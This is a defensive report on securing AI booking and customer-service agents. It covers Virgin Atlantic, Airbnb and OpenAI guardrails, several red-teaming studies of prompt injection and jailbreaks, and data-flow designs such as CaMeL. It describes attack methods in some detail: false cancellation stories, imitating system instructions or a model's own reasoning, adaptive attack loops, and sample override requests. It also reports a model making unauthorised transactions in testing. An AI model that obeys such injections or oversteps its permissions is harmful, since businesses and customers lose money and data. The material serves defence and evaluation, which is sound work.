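Customers' own AI assistants make the distinction even harder. An assistant that books a flight for its owner is a bot, and a detector that examines mouse movements or browser details may identify it as one. It may also behave like an attacker even though nobody intends harm. If a thousand travellers each have an assistant that holds seats on five flights while the traveller chooses one, at least 4,000 of the 5,000 holds will expire unpaid.

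On 11 November 2026 United Airlines banned AI agents from booking flights for travellers. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that the airline cited security risks and possible violations of federal rules. The security concern is reasonable, since an assistant needs the customer's personal and payment details to book. But a ban doesn't help United recognise an assistant that uses an ordinary browser, and the attackers who hold seats already ignore the rules.

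An airline could instead let assistants log in with their owner's permission and count their holds against the owner's account. Chiapponi and colleagues suggest reserving long holds for trusted customers, such as verified members of a loyalty programme. Travellers without an account could still book, directly or through an assistant, but would have to pay sooner.

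## Layered guardrails in use: Virgin Atlantic, Airbnb and OpenAI's airline example

Virgin Atlantic kept the AI assistant on its public website away from customers' bookings. Airbnb gave its assistant access and tried to filter out people who would misuse it, using several layers of guardrails so that an attack that gets past one may still fail at the next. OpenAI publishes a general template for such layers and sample code that applies it to an airline.

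### Virgin Atlantic's read-only Concierge

Virgin Atlantic's assistant, Concierge, answers anyone who opens the airline's main website or its holiday site. It runs on OpenAI's models and takes typed or spoken questions. It can search for flights and holidays, explain the Flying Club loyalty programme and give general help. In Computer Weekly's *How safer AI applications could be built* (2026), Mark O'Neill, who manages AI software engineering at the airline, describes what it lacks:

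- access to customers' accounts, so it has no points balance or address to reveal;
- a way to retrieve bookings, so a visitor who asks for strangers' reservations, as Tenable's researchers did, gets nothing;
- memory tied to anyone's identity, so one visitor can't extract what another said last week;
- tools that change anything, so it can't cancel a flight or lower a fare.

These restrictions work even if an attack goes undetected. A visitor who took full control of the model could still look up only what the website shows to everyone, if the credentials behind the search tools are as limited as the tools. The restrictions probably also helped the airline launch in 90 days, because it did not have to build an identity check.

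A read-only bot can still give false or off-brand replies, which worried O'Neill's team along with leaks of personal data. A false refund rule, for example, could put Virgin in the same position as Air Canada. In *Datadog Summit London 2026*, Choi (2026) reports from O'Neill's talk that the team tested Concierge by attacking it. They collected harmful questions in several risk categories and used persuasion techniques from published research, such as appeals to positive emotion, to turn them into more than 1,000 test prompts. They then checked whether the replies stayed within the airline's guidelines. O'Neill also advised companies to use an independent evaluator.

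Neither account of the talk gives the results. Even if Concierge had passed all 1,000 tests, its true failure rate on such prompts could be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, someone who tried 500 times would have a 78% chance of getting at least one bad answer. For Concierge, that would mean an embarrassing screenshot, but the same test result should do little to reassure the operator of a bot that can issue refunds.

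The airline uses monitoring software from Datadog, the conference's host, to trace every interaction with OpenAI's models. Its engineers use the traces to set up alerts and check the accuracy of answers. But customers often type personal data that nobody asked for, such as a booking reference and surname. An operator should therefore mask such details before storing conversations, even if its bot has no access to customer records.

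### Whether Concierge can book a flight

Other descriptions of Concierge seem to contradict O'Neill's. Virgin Atlantic advertised it at launch as a way to "plan, book, and dream about future travels". Palamountain (2026) wrote in *Virgin Atlantic unveils OpenAI-powered travel concierge* that guests could also use it to manage trips. Briefly's *Virgin Airways AI travel bot*, which summarises a report in The Register, describes Concierge as completing bookings through the airline's APIs.

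O'Neill's version is more credible because he works on the system, named specific functions it lacks, and spoke in March 2026, months after the launch publicity. That publicity is also consistent with a bot that finds a flight and then sends the customer to the ordinary booking page. Virgin's app inside ChatGPT works this way, according to TravelMole. The airline's chief financial officer, Oliver Byers, described managing bookings as part of the "vision" for Concierge in OpenAI's *How Virgin Atlantic uses AI to enhance every step of travel* (2025).

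It is less clear what Concierge can do in the mobile app that the airline released in 2026. Customers can use the app to book flights, choose seats and check in, and Virgin Atlantic says the built-in Concierge helps with "account queries". That could mean explaining how to earn points or telling a customer how many she has, and only the second needs account access. In June, London Tech Week advertised a session on how Concierge was "evolving to cover the full customer journey". But in November, the app's listing in Apple's store still described only help with trips and accounts, and none of these sources states that Concierge can change a booking.

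If Virgin adds account access in the app, it can use the login to tie each lookup to a verified customer. The website version would still need to be blocked from calling the same tools. The software behind the tools should enforce this by checking for a logged-in session.

### Airbnb's filters, in order

Airbnb's support assistant can trigger account actions, so a successful attack could do more than produce a bad answer. Weiping Peng, a distinguished engineer at Airbnb, presented its defences at a software conference in November 2026. As QCon San Francisco (2026) describes them, they work in this order:

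1. Ordinary software strips encoding tricks and other disguises from the message before any model reads it.
2. Classifiers trained for the purpose check the message for jailbreaks, prompt injection and harmful content.
3. The agent drafts a reply, and classifiers check the draft as well.
4. Enforcement measures take account of repeated offences instead of judging each request in isolation.

The clean-up comes first because a classifier that recognises an attack in plain words may miss it when the attacker puts invisible characters between the letters. Clean-up rules are fast and always give the same result, but they can damage honest messages, such as those in Persian, which uses an invisible character in its spelling. The agent has to receive the same cleaned text as the classifiers, or it may act on text they never checked.

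The check on the draft can catch an attack that looked harmless as input but led to an abusive or revealing reply. It comes too late to stop a tool call that the agent made while preparing the reply. If the agent has already cancelled someone's stay, blocking its confirmation message only hides the cancellation. QCon San Francisco's description mentions neither a filter on tool calls nor how Airbnb verifies customers, though Airbnb presumably requires a login for any action on an account.

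When Airbnb blocks a message, it also removes the message from the conversation history so that it can't influence later replies. With a design like Eurostar's, however, the visitor could put the message back.

The clean-up and the classifiers work without identifying the user, and removing a message requires only a record of the current conversation. But the measures against repeat offenders depend on a known user, or at least some way to recognise the same person in a new chat window.

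Those measures make the same classifiers much more effective. Suppose the classifiers catch 95% of an attacker's attempts, 0.5% succeed, and the rest fail unnoticed. An anonymous attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success. If the attacker has to log in and the operator suspends the account at the third catch, the attacker must succeed before being caught three times. Ignoring the attempts that fail unnoticed, each attempt is a catch with probability 0.95 ÷ 0.955, so the attacker's chance of success is

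1 − (0.95 ÷ 0.955)³ ≈ 1.6%

The operator of a public chatbot has to rely on network addresses and browser fingerprints to identify users, but the people who held airline seats at Amadeus changed theirs within hours.

Waiting for a third catch also protects honest customers. If the classifiers wrongly flag 0.5% of honest messages, a customer who sends 40 messages has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 1 in 900 chance of three or more. These figures assume the errors are independent, but a customer whose normal writing resembles an attack will trigger the classifiers repeatedly.

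Airbnb looked for such errors before letting the filters block anything. In a "shadow run", a filter processes real messages and records what it would have blocked, without interrupting the conversation. One run revealed a configuration that would have blocked legitimate messages. Airbnb uses a language model to label real traffic for these measurements, so it can check large numbers of messages. But the measurement will miss an error if the labelling model and the classifier misread the same kind of message.

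Airbnb can also respond to a new attack in stages. Its engineers can first block particular wording with a pattern-matching rule, then describe the attack in the instructions to a general-purpose model, and later train a classifier to recognise it. The first step is the quickest but the easiest to evade by rewording. The engineers release these changes as configuration settings, so they don't have to wait for a new model to finish training.

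### OpenAI's template and airline demo

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for companies building their first agents, recommends similar layers. A relevance classifier flags off-topic questions, and a safety classifier looks for jailbreaks and prompt injections. A moderation filter catches hate speech and threats, while simple rules limit message length and block listed phrases. Another filter checks replies for personal data.

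The guide also recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. A high rating can trigger a further check before the tool runs. At Coral Cloud, the weather lookup would be low risk and a refund high risk. An operator should not assume that a read-only tool is low risk, because Tenable's travel agent leaked the card details through one.

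A person takes over when an action is high-risk or the agent keeps failing, as Maginative's *How to Build AI Agents* explains. This helps honest customers with unusual problems. It also lets an attacker reach an employee by deliberately making the agent fail, so the employee needs to verify the customer too.

OpenAI doesn't present these filters as sufficient. The guide tells developers to combine them with authentication, authorization and strict access controls, and OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* calls the built-in guardrails of its Agent Builder tool "not foolproof". The two documents are not entirely consistent. The safety page warns developers never to put untrusted text into the instructions that take precedence over the user's messages, but the guide's sample instructions include a blank for the customer's first name. If customers can fill in that field themselves, one of them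 could enter an instruction instead of a name.

OpenAI's open-source airline demo implements part of the template. One agent sorts incoming questions and passes them to specialist agents, one of which handles cancellations. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI open sourced a new customer service agent framework*, a relevance guardrail blocks requests for poetry and a jailbreak guardrail blocks attempts to obtain the system instructions. In the walkthrough included with the code, both guardrails produce the same polite reply that the agent can only answer questions about airline travel. This is sensible because an attacker could learn from a more specific reply which filter to work on.

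The demo's cancellation agent validates the customer's confirmation number before cancelling a flight. That prevents a typing error from cancelling the wrong booking, but the number alone doesn't prove that the customer owns the booking, as the leaks at Frontier showed.

A simpler airline example in OpenAI's developer kit has fewer protections. Praxen's *Airline Customer Service Agent Analysis Report* (2026), an automated review of its code, found that the seat-change tool accepts any confirmation number and seat the model supplies. The tool doesn't check who the customer is, who owns the booking or whether the seat is free. The example also generates a random flight number and uses none of the kit's guardrails or approval steps.

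Praxen rates three of these findings as critical, which would be fair for a live airline, but the example is a teaching aid that changes a seat only in the program's memory. The danger is that a developer connects it to a real reservation system and assumes the missing checks are somewhere else. The guardrails in the fuller demo would not supply those checks, because a polite request to change a stranger's seat is on topic and contains no jailbreak.

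### A refund request and an honest correction

A diagram in OpenAI's guide follows a message telling the agent to disregard its instructions and refund $1,000. The message is short enough to pass the length limit and contains nothing hateful, so it also passes the moderation filter. It may pass the relevance check too, since refunds are normal airline business. The safety classifier or the list of blocked phrases could still detect the attempt to override the instructions. The sender is then told to try again.

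Suppose a verified customer falsely writes that the airline cancelled his flight and owes him $1,000. An honest customer could send the same message, so nothing in it would trigger the filters, and the agent prepares a refund. If the operator has rated the refund tool as high risk, an employee or another check now has to approve it. Rereading the conversation won't help much. The airline has to look up whether the customer had a booking, whether it cancelled the flight and how much he paid, then send any refund to the original card.

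The timing of the checks also matters. According to the developer panqiwei's notes on the guide, OpenAI's kit lets the agent start work while the guardrails are still checking the message, and interrupts it if they find a problem. This saves time when the agent is only writing a reply, but if it calls a fast refund tool, the refund may go through before the classifier finishes. An operator can avoid this by making every state-changing tool wait for the guardrail results.

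A filter can block an innocent message while letting a lie through. Suppose a customer asks to cancel her outbound flight, realises she meant the return, and writes, "Ignore my last message, I meant the flight home." The message is on topic, but an overcautious filter blocks it because its opening resembles a common prompt injection.

If the operator also removes blocked messages from the history, her correction disappears but the original request remains, so the agent might cancel the wrong flight. A confirmation screen that names the flight would protect her. The operator could also suspend all changes after a block until the customer restates the whole request. If the operator counts repeat offences, it should review the message more closely before counting this block as one.

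### The price of filtering

Even an accurate filter may block more innocent messages than hostile ones. Suppose one message in 1,000 is hostile, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it blocks 950 hostile ones and 4,995 innocent ones, so 84% of its blocks are mistakes.

Each extra layer can also block legitimate messages. If a company uses four such filters and their errors are independent, about 18% of conversations with ten customer messages will have at least one legitimate message blocked. Real filters probably make some of the same mistakes, which would lower the figure. These percentages are illustrative, and neither Airbnb nor OpenAI gives a measured error rate in these descriptions.

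Relevance is particularly hard to define for a travel assistant. OpenAI's guide uses a question about the height of the Empire State Building as an example of what a company's bot should reject. That makes sense for a bank, but someone planning a holiday in New York could reasonably ask Concierge the same thing. A broad definition lets in more people who want free computing, like those who used Chipotle's chatbot for coding, while a narrow one makes the assistant less useful to customers.

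Supporting many languages also makes filtering harder. Travelpress repeats Virgin's promise that Concierge can help "in any language". A list of blocked English phrases won't catch an attack written in Portuguese, and a classifier trained mainly on English may miss attacks or block harmless messages in other languages. An operator that makes this promise has to test its filters in far more languages than its staff are likely to speak.

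Filtering also makes customers wait. Checks that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one, but a check on the complete draft can't start until the agent has finished writing. The customer sees nothing until that check is done, whereas an unfiltered chatbot can show its reply as it writes. The delay is more noticeable in spoken conversation, where even a two-second silence can make the caller start talking again.

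Virgin avoids some of these problems by keeping its website bot read-only, but its customers lose useful functions that Delta offers. In August 2026, Delta's *More control, fewer taps* announced that every member of the airline's loyalty programme could use its assistant in the Delta app. The assistant has access to a member's upcoming trips, can help with rebooking during disruptions, and can cancel an eligible flight and submit a refund request within the chat. So far it can cancel only whole itineraries, and Delta still labels it a beta.

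Requiring membership of Delta's programme gives the airline an account to suspend and a customer ID to check each booking against, but it doesn't keep attackers out, because joining is free.

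## How models and filters perform under attack

Companies seldom publish failure rates for their guardrails, so an operator has to rely on researchers' tests and the scores AI developers report for their own models. In these tests, the attacker's chance of success ranges from one in ten thousand to near certainty. It depends largely on who is attacking, how many tries they get and whether they can adjust to the defence.

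### Talking an airline agent out of its rules

Many tests of customer-service agents build on tau-bench, which Yao and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an airline and a shop. The agent gets a written company policy and tools that read or change a database, while a second language model plays the customer. The test compares the agent's tool calls with the correct ones. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, but they don't plan to deceive the agent.

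Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, gave the customers a strategy. They kept the 20 airline tasks (out of 50) in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. Their attacker, CRAFT, is a team of language models that divide the work:

- one picks out the parts of the policy that stand in the way;
- one plans a false story that would satisfy them;
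- one lists true details that the customer should keep quiet about;
- one holds the conversation with the agent, for up to 30 turns.

A customer whose plans have changed might claim that the airline cancelled her flight and avoid mentioning that she has a basic economy fare. The attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the forbidden action.

CRAFT succeeded in 70% of conversations with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 50% for emotional appeals and 35% for a well-known jailbreak prompt. The original tau-bench customers, who just asked for what they wanted, got it in 42.5%, so this agent often broke the rules without any attack. The jailbreak prompt may even have made the agent more likely to refuse, though with 80 conversations per method, the difference between 35% and 42.5% could be chance.

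The researchers ran each of the 20 scenarios four times, and CRAFT succeeded at least once in 17 of them. They also tested three changes to the agent's prompt: stating that the policy outranks the customer, repeating the whole policy before every reply, and repeating only the relevant parts. Repeating only the relevant parts worked best, but CRAFT still succeeded within four tries in more than 80% of scenarios, averaged over five models.

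CRAFT had the full policy, which an outside attacker may not have, although airlines publish many of their fare rules. Without its policy-analysis component, CRAFT's success rate fell to 55%, still higher than the rate for customers who simply asked. A cancellation tool that checked the fare type, insurance and flight status itself would have refused these requests whatever the customer claimed.

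For the shop, Nakash and colleagues added a rule requiring the agent to authenticate customers before sensitive actions, and tested it in 30 scenarios. CRAFT got the GPT-4o agent to skip the check in 2.5% of conversations (one in 40), and succeeded within four tries in two scenarios. The weakest model, Qwen2.5, skipped it in 31.7% of conversations and within four tries in 14 scenarios. This rule is probably easier to follow than a fare rule because the agent doesn't have to judge whether a story is true. It is also the rule an anonymous agent most needs to keep.

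### A month of attacks for prize money

Nakash and colleagues used software to carry out their attacks, while the security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a public contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. In one deployment, a user persuaded a medical assistant to open another patient's records.

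More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The paper's main measure, successes divided by sessions, is higher at 12.7% because a session could include several attempts. Direct attacks by the user succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and indirect attacks through planted text succeeded in 27.1%. When the goal was a forbidden action rather than forbidden information, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones.

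The models were therefore already much better at resisting their own users than at resisting third parties. But the contestants eventually got every model to misbehave in every way the organisers had specified. They often imitated text that a model might trust more than a visitor's message, such as new system instructions, the model's own reasoning or a notice that the session had restarted. Varda's attacker similarly copied a payment record and the agent's own style.

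The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. A single attack per target broke between 20% and 60% of the targets, depending on the model. Ten attacks per target broke nearly all of them on most models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to break.

The replay rates come from a selection of the best attacks, so they exaggerate what an average contestant could do. But they are a fair guide to what someone could do with a collection of attacks that had worked elsewhere. One template, with only the request changed, succeeded on 58% of the targets on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

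### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

The contest tested models in agents with written policies. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, including four filters of the kind an operator might put in front of a chatbot. Most of the defences' developers had reported near-zero attack success rates.

The researchers, many of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. An adaptive attack is a loop:

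1. Write several candidate attacks.
2. Try them on the defended model and score how close each one came.
3. Keep the best.
4. Revise those and start again.

The researchers used both language models and people to do the revising, and held a contest with more than 500 participants.

Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, rearrange the prompt to separate the user's task from outside text. Against these, attacks from a standard list had success rates as low as 1%, but the adaptive search raised the rates above 95%. A third defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model on example attacks, and the adaptive search raised the attack success rate against it from 2% to 96%.

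The filters did little better. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's commercial product Model Armor, used with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful injections described the harmful step as a routine requirement of the user's task. A filter strict enough to catch these injections would also block a lot of ordinary text, and these filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

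Stacking several filters didn't solve the problem either, which suggests that layered guardrails are a weak defence against skilled attackers. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters a lightweight and useful way to stop unsophisticated ones.

The test favoured the attackers by giving their search program the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which no public chatbot should reveal. But the human contestants, with only limited feedback, still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the filters. Keeping the defence secret helped only a little. Against MELON, which reruns the agent's task without the user's request and looks for suspicious tool calls, the search succeeded 76% of the time without details of how the defence worked and 95% of the time with them.

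The researchers gave themselves a large computing budget because they wanted to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. An operator therefore can't use their percentages to estimate how many messages a stranger would have to send. Most of the filter results also concern planted text, not a user's own messages.

### Why a fixed list flatters a filter

Suppose a developer tests a filter on 100 known attacks and it stops 99. The reported attack success rate is 1%, which is the average over the list. An attacker doesn't pick from the list at random. He looks for the one that gets through and then uses it every time. If *s*(*a*) is the chance that attack *a* succeeds, the test measures

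(*s*(*a*₁) + *s*(*a*₂) + … + *s*(*a*₁₀₀)) ÷ 100

while the attacker is searching for the largest *s*(*a*) among all the attacks he can think of, including those that nobody has put on a list.

The list is also a poor sample of future attacks. It contains attacks that had worked on earlier systems, and developers often train their filters on the same attacks or similar ones, so a filter can score well by recognising familiar wording. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public lists were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

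Adaptive attackers need many tries and some response to each. An anonymous chatbot offers both, because they can keep opening new windows and use each refusal or blocked message to see which version to revise. Once they find wording that works, their chance of success on the next booking may be close to 100%. The usual retry formula doesn't account for this increase because it assumes a constant chance per attempt. Attackers can also sell the wording to others.

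An attacker can also do part of the search for a working attack away from the operator's system. All the tested filters except Model Armor are openly available, so the attacker can practise on a private copy without alerting the operator. Attacks in the Gray Swan contest often transferred between models, especially from more robust models to weaker ones. The operator's best defence is to notice a successful attack and block it quickly, as Airbnb's engineers try to do, but this works only if the first success leaves a visible trace.

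### The scores of models in 2026

AI developers publish their own test results in system cards, the reports they release with new models. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), and, for Anthropic's Claude models, Digital Applied (2026) and VentureBeat. The Gemini figure comes from the experiment by Kurakin and colleagues.

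| Model and test | Attacker | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | User | One | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | User | One | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Third party | One | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Third party | One | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's attacks | Third party | Up to 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | Third party | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with safeguards | Third party | Up to 200 | 57.1% |
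| Gemini 4 Argon, filters off | Third party | Up to 320 | 34% |

OpenAI and Anthropic released newer versions in November 2026, which may do better. Attacks are succeeding less often as models improve. SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that one adaptive attack on an email assistant succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. A year later, success rates that high are unusual for a single attempt on a leading model.

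Much of OpenAI's improvement comes from GPT-Red, a language model it trained to write attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red's injections and continued the approach with Astra. According to IT Brief UK, injections that imitate a model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-Red is also a strong attacker, succeeding in 84% of scenarios in a copy of the injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, compared with 13% for human participants. In 2025, by contrast, Nasr and colleagues found that people collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search broke 69%. That earlier comparison set hundreds of people against one program, but automated attackers have clearly improved, and an anonymous chatbot is least able to deter cheap automated attacks.

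OpenAI also uses GPT-Red for the single-attempt tests in the table, so those scores partly measure how well a model has learned to resist the attacker it trained with. At 0.21% per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts on Astra would succeed about 3% of the time, but with outside attacks from Gray Swan the rate was 8.5%. The scenarios differ, so the two rates are only roughly comparable. Gray Swan's test uses a fixed list of 1,810 attacks from contests held before Astra's release, and someone who could adapt them to Astra might do better. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the same test was 27.0%.

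Fable 5's 0.41% is harder to interpret. It could be the share of scenarios that an attacker broke within 200 attempts, which would be an excellent result. It could also be the share of individual attempts that succeeded, in which case at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed 56% of the time. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, which makes the first reading more plausible. But results from coding may not carry over to customer service. Opus 4.6 resisted attacks far better when coding than when operating a screen, where safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

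Models of the same generation can differ widely in how well they resist attack. Planted instructions were about 14 times as likely to succeed against GPT-6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra. An operator who answers millions of routine questions may not want to pay for a developer's strongest model, and that model's scores may not apply to the others. Size isn't a reliable guide either. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

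### What the user tests leave out

Six of the eight figures in the table are for attacks in which a third party plants text. The main threat to a public booking agent is the user, and the two figures for that attacker look very reassuring. They come from tests of whether a user can override the developer's or operator's instructions, and 0.01% is far below the 5.7% of sessions in the 2025 contest, even allowing for several attempts per session.

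A customer who falsely says the airline cancelled her flight satisfies the agent's rules without trying to override them. A model could therefore score 99.99% on the override test and still act on her claim. The people who took over Instagram accounts also made requests that the recovery tool was built to handle, so their messages might not have counted as attacks.

Tests of customer-service agents are closer to this problem. Li and colleagues' automated caller got past authentication in 9% to 18% of attempts when the voice models could read customer records. The tests did not use GPT-6, so newer models might do better. But this success rate is about a thousand times the override rate, so the two probably don't measure the same thing.

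Tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, adds a telecom company to the airline and the shop. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), each task requires the agent either to refuse a forbidden request or to make a permitted change correctly. The simulated customers aren't strategic liars like CRAFT's, so a high score is evidence that an agent follows its rules with ordinary customers. Nobody appears to have published results from repeating the CRAFT attacks on the leading models of late 2026. Repeating them on its own agent, with its own policy and tools, would be one of the more useful tests an airline could run.

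Operators should also ask for results after many attempts. OpenAI already measures whether a model withstands all *n* jailbreak attempts by an adaptive attacker, but its headline figure for user injections is only an average per query.

### One success in ten thousand

If the 0.01% rate did apply to a booking agent, an attacker would need 10,000 attempts on average for the first success, and would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 independent attempts. OpenAI rounds the score, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%, which puts that chance between 39% and 78%. An attacker could send that many chats only with a script, and a sudden rise in refused requests should be easy to notice.

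Whether repeated attempts are worthwhile depends on what the attacker gains from a success. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the first success costs *c* ÷ *p* on average. At one cent per attempt, that is $100 at the 0.01% rate, but only 40 cents at the 2.5% rate at which CRAFT got GPT-4o to skip authentication. Spending $100 would be worthwhile for a free $600 ticket, but not for a 10% voucher. If the same wording works again, later tickets cost almost nothing, and the operator's loss depends mainly on how many the attacker can get before someone notices.

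A low attack success rate is therefore good enough for some tools and not for others. If an attack makes Coral Cloud's chatbot invent a kayaking time once in 10,000 attempts, the resort can apologise. It can also correct a booking moved to the wrong day, as long as the guest finds out in time. A refund to a stranger's card or a changed email address may be impossible to reverse, and one successful email change is enough to take over the account.

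Models also make mistakes with such tools without an attack. OpenAI tested Astra on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases even when its instructions specified when to ask for approval. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. But the 4.3% rate is hundreds of times the override rate, and an operator who looked only at injection scores would miss it.

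## Designs that stay safe when the model is fooled

Operators can depend less on these scores if they assume an attacker will eventually control everything the model writes, and build the surrounding software so that the attacker can still do little harm. Researchers have published many such designs since 2025, but most are for assistants with a trusted user, so only part of the protection carries over to an agent that serves strangers.

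### Six patterns and two customer-facing examples

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from one principle: after an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each of their six patterns gives up some flexibility:

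- in the action selector, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results;
- in plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data;
- in map-reduce, a separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns something harmless, such as a number or a yes or no;
- in the dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model calls the tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools;
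- in code-then-execute, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a computer program;
- in context minimization, the software deletes the user's message after the model has turned it into a request, so that the message can't influence the reply.

One of the paper's examples is a furniture shop's chatbot that can file returns and cancel orders. A visitor might get it to return someone else's order. The paper covers this risk in one sentence, which proposes requiring a login at that point or blocking the session from other customers' data. It then treats embarrassing replies as the main remaining problem. A topic classifier is a weak defense against them because it gives one verdict on the whole message, and a visitor can combine a question about sofas with an unrelated one. An action selector that matches each message to a list of approved requests is stricter, but it rejects legitimate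 requests that the developers didn't foresee.

Context minimization fits the Chevrolet case well. The model turns the visitor's message into a search for current offers, the software deletes the message, and the model writes its reply from the search results alone. The visitor's demand for a one-dollar price is no longer there to influence the reply.

The other example is a booking assistant with two possible attackers. A customer might reserve a table for six and also ask which allergies earlier customers had recorded. A hotel might add an instruction to its description telling the assistant to book the expensive suite. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving the assistant only the customer's own access rights, which stops the first attack. Having a quarantined model assess the hotels protects the plan from the second. A public booking agent that reads outside content needs both defenses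 because each addresses only one of the attacks.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a code-then-execute design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Suppose a logged-in traveller asks her assistant to book the hotel her brother recommended in an email. Going by the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, CaMeL would handle this as follows:

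1. The privileged model sees her request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the hotel's name and books a room.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the hotel's name.
4. The interpreter stores the name with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against the operator's rules.

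If the email contains a planted instruction to forward her passport, the assistant won't send it, because no line in the program sends a passport. The planted text could still make the quarantined model return the wrong hotel. To reduce that risk, the operator can use the tags to require the traveller's confirmation before the assistant books anything named only in an email.

### What CaMeL achieves on AgentDojo, and what it costs

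AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, team chat and travel, and 35 attacker goals. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to test ten defences against an attacker program that rewrote its injections over six rounds. The filter PIGuard had stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten ones succeeded 28% of the time. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

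Less rigid designs kept more of the agent's usefulness. Progent restricts the agent's tool calls to what the task needs, and ROPE checks whether sensitive values trace back to the user. Each lowered the task completion rate by at most seven percentage points, and attacks succeeded no more than 11% of the time in any task category. Some of the researchers who ran these tests also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be welcome.

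*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo tasks divided among teams of agents, in which a lead agent delegates to specialists. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. CaMeL reduced the rate for GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The attacks were a fixed set, so this result is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 would resist an attacker who adapts. CaMeL's restriction on the plan also holds for attacks nobody has tried yet.

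On a second benchmark, of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The researchers had not set any security rules for the interpreter to enforce, and adding some would probably have lowered it further.

All the attacks that still succeeded exploited the handover between agents. The lead agent copied text from an outside source into its instructions to a specialist, which treated the text as trusted. An airline that uses one agent to sort questions and others to answer them, as in OpenAI's demo, has the same weak point. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's creators, fixed the flaw by sending instructions and data separately and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains tool output. No attack in the test succeeded after that.

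*ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool requests. A fixed plan is also awkward for tasks that change along the way. When an airline cancels a flight, the next step depends on which other flights have seats and whether the passenger needs a hotel. *Trident* (2026) cites the argument that such tasks require the agent to revise its plan, and that ambiguous cases should go to the user.

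### When the user is the attacker

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, as do Ma and colleagues, who place the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads. In an anonymous session, the request comes from a stranger and can itself be the attack, with no planted text to quarantine. If the stranger asks to cancel booking 4417, the privileged model writes a program that does so, and the interpreter runs it exactly as written.

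The operator could add a rule that only a booking's verified owner may cancel it. That would work, but the protection would come from the rule and the identity check, which the booking software can enforce without CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that plan-then-execute doesn't stop injections in the user's own message. They added context minimization partly for this reason, though it protects the reply more than the choice of action.

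Data-flow designs can still protect a public agent when it reads hotel descriptions or reviews, and an employee's assistant when it later reads a stranger's support ticket.

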